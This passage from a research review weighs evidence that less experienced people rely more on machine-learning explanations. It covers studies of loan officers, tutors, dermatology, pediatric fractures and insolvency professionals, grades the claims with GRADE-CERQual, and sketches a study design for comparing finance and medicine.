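The rating belongs to the finding, so a good study can contribute to a weak one.

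### Do less experienced people lean more on explanations?

Many researchers believe that machine-learning explanations influence less experienced people more. This can mean that less experienced people follow the system's answer more, or that the reasons shown with the answer persuade them more. If a junior loan officer would have accepted a figure of 46% without an explanation, the explanation has not persuaded them.

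Nah and Benbasat compared 18 loan professionals with 27 business students, all in groups of three. They measured how far each group's six ratings of the firm were from those of the senior analysts whose knowledge had gone into the program. Students and professionals were about equally far away before they used the program. Afterwards, the student groups were 4.9 points away on average and the professional groups 6.8, so the students had moved more towards the program's conclusions. Because the researchers treated the analysts' ratings as correct, the program never gave what counted as bad advice, and nobody could over-rely on it. Every group also had the explanations, so this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the program's conclusions.

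*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that studied incomes and biographies, did separate the two. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from a crowdsourcing site to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, and the AI misjudged four in each set. The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer in those cases.

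| What people saw | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI's answer only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Answer and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Answer, reasons and highlighting | 71.8% | 83.9% |

The non-tutors followed wrong answers more often than the tutors even without an explanation. Adding written reasons raised the tutors' error rate by 9 percentage points and the non-tutors' by only 4, so if anything the reasons affected the tutors more. Adding highlighting had no effect on the tutors and slightly raised the non-tutors' error rate. These results don't suggest that explanations in general affect novices more, though the researchers didn't test whether the effects differed between the groups, and each condition had only four wrong answers.

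The tutors were also no better at the task. Without the AI, they were right 69.6% of the time and the non-tutors 71.4%. They had as much reason as the non-tutors to follow the AI, which was right 80% of the time, and following it less lowered their accuracy. Their resistance may have come from feeling like experts. They were 22 years old on average, compared with 39 for the non-tutors, so age could also have contributed.

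### Skin photographs

The best evidence that explanations mislead novices more comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model.

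The written explanation made lay people follow the AI more than the bare prediction did, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the written explanation and by 8.6 with the bare prediction. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the written explanation and by 14.6 with the bare prediction.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, and wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department, describes the effect as fading sharply with clinical training. But the physicians had a much harder task, because they had to name the disease themselves, and without the AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. If they were about that accurate on the photographs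 the AI got wrong, their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points even if they had followed every wrong prediction.

Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments aren't directly comparable, and they also had 320 medical students do the physicians' task. This was a good idea, but one of their main measures is also hard to compare between groups. They classed people as "deferential" if they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong, and each person saw only two or three such cases. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would be classed as deferential about three times in four. The share of deferential people was about 7 points higher among students than among physicians, but a less knowledgeable group would have a higher share even if nobody in either group looked at the AI.

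The physicians deferred to the AI 19 percentage points more often when they saw its answer and written explanation before giving their own diagnosis than when they answered first. The researchers assigned the order at random, so a difference in skill is a less likely explanation. If this result holds, the physicians' resistance depended partly on having already committed to an answer.

Clinical experience may not help much outside a doctor's own specialty either. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, had a few primary care clinicians think aloud while diagnosing fictional patients with balance disorders. The clinicians averaged 6.5 years of experience but had no special knowledge of these disorders. Fuller explanations increased their trust in the system and led some to accept wrong suggestions, while sparser ones made them doubt it and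 rely too much on themselves.

### A medical study with too few people

*Can Less Be More?* appears to directly support the claim. De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) had 11 physicians and 10 medical students decide how to treat children's broken forearms. One system recommended and explained a diagnosis and treatment. The other let people test their own ideas and gave feedback on each. According to the summary, only novices tended to over-rely, and they did so with the system that left more of the decision to them.

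The results don't establish that students and physicians differed. The researchers calculated how much each person's accuracy on wrong cases differed between the two systems, then compared the groups. The average difference was 0.70 for students and −0.27 for physicians, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time if the groups were the same (p = 0.211). The students' 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 2.3, so they may have done equally well with both systems. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign. In the text, a positive number means better results with the system that made recommendations, but in the note under the table it means the reverse.

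De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their study was probably too small and that the data supported none of their hypotheses, but a reviewer who read only the summary would count it in favour of the claim. *Show Me How* (2025) could also mislead such a reviewer, because it describes novices as tending to over-rely on a chatbot's explanations even though the researchers did not measure over-reliance directly.

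### Insolvency professionals and the timing of explanations

Arnold and colleagues' study of 146 insolvency professionals contradicts the simple version of the claim. The system gave explanations at two points. While entering information about a case, users could ask how the facts related to one another. After the system made its recommendation, they could ask about the reasons for it.

The junior professionals used the early explanations and definitions of terms more, while the partners and managers made more use of explanations about procedure and those that came after the advice. The more the partners and managers used these later explanations, the more they followed the recommendation.

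However, the participants chose which explanations to open. A partner who was already inclined to accept the advice may have opened the explanation to confirm it, in which case the explanation did not cause the agreement. To test whether explanations cause agreement, researchers would have to randomly assign which partners could see them.

### What survives

Less experienced people do not consistently rely more on explanations. Written explanations had a large effect on lay people judging moles, but they affected tutors at least as much as non-tutors. Explanations given after the advice were also associated with greater agreement among senior insolvency professionals.

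There is better support for a narrower claim, that people with less experience of a subject tend to follow the system's answer more, whether it is right or wrong. The students moved further towards the financial program, and the non-tutors followed the AI more even when it gave no reasons. Ford and Keane's participants also missed more mistakes with unfamiliar numerals than with familiar ones. The claim deserves moderate confidence, but it doesn't mean that less experienced people decide worse with an AI, since following a system that is usually right is often a good policy.

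GRADE-CERQual isn't suitable for rating that claim, because the evidence comes mainly from experiments. It is suitable for a third claim, that less experienced people use explanations to learn about the subject, while more experienced people use them to check conclusions. In Mao and Benbasat's study, novices asked for more of the explanations that taught general finance. Novices and experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study showed a similar difference in how they used the SHAP charts.

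| GRADE-CERQual question | Judgment of the third claim |
|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Moderate concerns. Naqvi and colleagues told people to use the charts, and their interviews helped decide who was an expert |
| Coherence | Minor concerns. The insolvency professionals' choices fit, but Naqvi and colleagues' paper gives conflicting labels for two participants |
| Adequacy | Serious concerns. Only two studies recorded what both groups said as they worked |
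| Relevance | Moderate concerns. One used an expert system from the 1990s, the other used data on the Titanic, and no real decision depended on either |

Confidence in the claim is low. The claim gives a bank good reason to observe its junior and senior officers separately, but not yet to build them different displays.

### Varying the domain on purpose

Researchers can vary the domain within one study instead of comparing separate studies from different domains. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) showed 27 people the same type of explanation for four imaginary systems, which recommended bail decisions, recommended university admissions, recognised facial expressions and identified speakers from their voices. Each explanation described the system's training data under five headings, including how the data was collected, whom it represented and what problems it had. Participants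 read each explanation, rated the system, and gave an interview of 40 to 60 minutes at the end.

Keeping the explanation format the same removes one of the usual obstacles to comparing domains. If participants reacted differently to the bail and voice systems, the difference couldn't be because one used a bar chart and the other used prose. It also couldn't come from recruiting different people for each system, since the same people saw all four.

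But the systems differed in their training data as well as their domain. The bail and facial-expression systems always had flawed data, with small samples and unbalanced groups, while the admissions and voice systems always had fairly balanced data. Median trust was 26.5 out of 42 for the systems with flawed data and 31 for the others. The flawed data are the most likely reason, but people may also be more wary of bail software whatever its data. To separate these effects, the researchers could have made a good and a flawed version of all four systems and shown each participant two good and two flawed ones, swapping the versions for half of the participants.

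In the interviews, all 27 participants wanted explanations for systems that make life-changing decisions, and 11 said that a system's importance would affect how carefully they read. These were predictions about their own behaviour. Participants had just read four explanations on a screen, so logging the time they spent on each would have given a first check on those predictions.

Anik and Bunt also grouped people by their knowledge of machine learning and found no significant difference in any rating. With eight to ten people per group, they could easily have missed a real one. Someone who had taken a single course in machine learning could count as an "expert". The study did not compare people by their knowledge of courts or admissions, and a judge reading about the bail data might have noticed different problems. In the interviews, some machine-learning experts worried that other people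 wouldn't understand the explanations, but the non-experts found them clear and useful.

### Studies built for comparison

Suppose the bank and a group of family doctors wanted to find out whether people use similar past cases differently in finance and medicine. They could ask both loan officers and doctors to decide on loans and to judge whether a mole looks dangerous. Each group would be experienced in one task and new to the other.

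Suppose loan officers and doctors each use explanations to decide on loans and to judge moles. If inexperience makes people rely on explanations, the officers should rely on them more for moles and the doctors more for loans. If both groups rely on them more for moles, the cause is probably something about that task. If the doctors rely on them more than the officers do for both tasks, the cause is probably something about the doctors, such as their training or their habits with software. Researchers could not distinguish these possibilities using separate studies of officers deciding on loans and doctors judging moles.

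Both tasks would need the same layout, the same number of similar cases and the same share of wrong predictions. They should also be about equally hard for people working without the AI, or the teams would have the problem Xu and colleagues had with their physicians. Some cases should show a prediction without an explanation, to separate the effects of the two. Everyone should have the same time per case, though the teams can halve it for a random half of the cases to test the effect of a deadline.

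Two teams studying different professions should use the same think-aloud script and codebook, and coders from both teams should label some recordings from each profession. The teams should record every participant's experience with the subject, AI and the display in the same way, so that "expert" means the same thing in both reports. Publishing transcripts from participants who consent would give later reviewers more to work from than a few chosen quotations.

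Stakes would remain the hardest thing to match, because decisions about invented loans or photographed moles lack the consequences of real lending and diagnosis. Researchers could vary the payment for correct answers, but they would learn more by also watching a few of the same loan officers and doctors at work, where they would see who tracks how often staff override the model.
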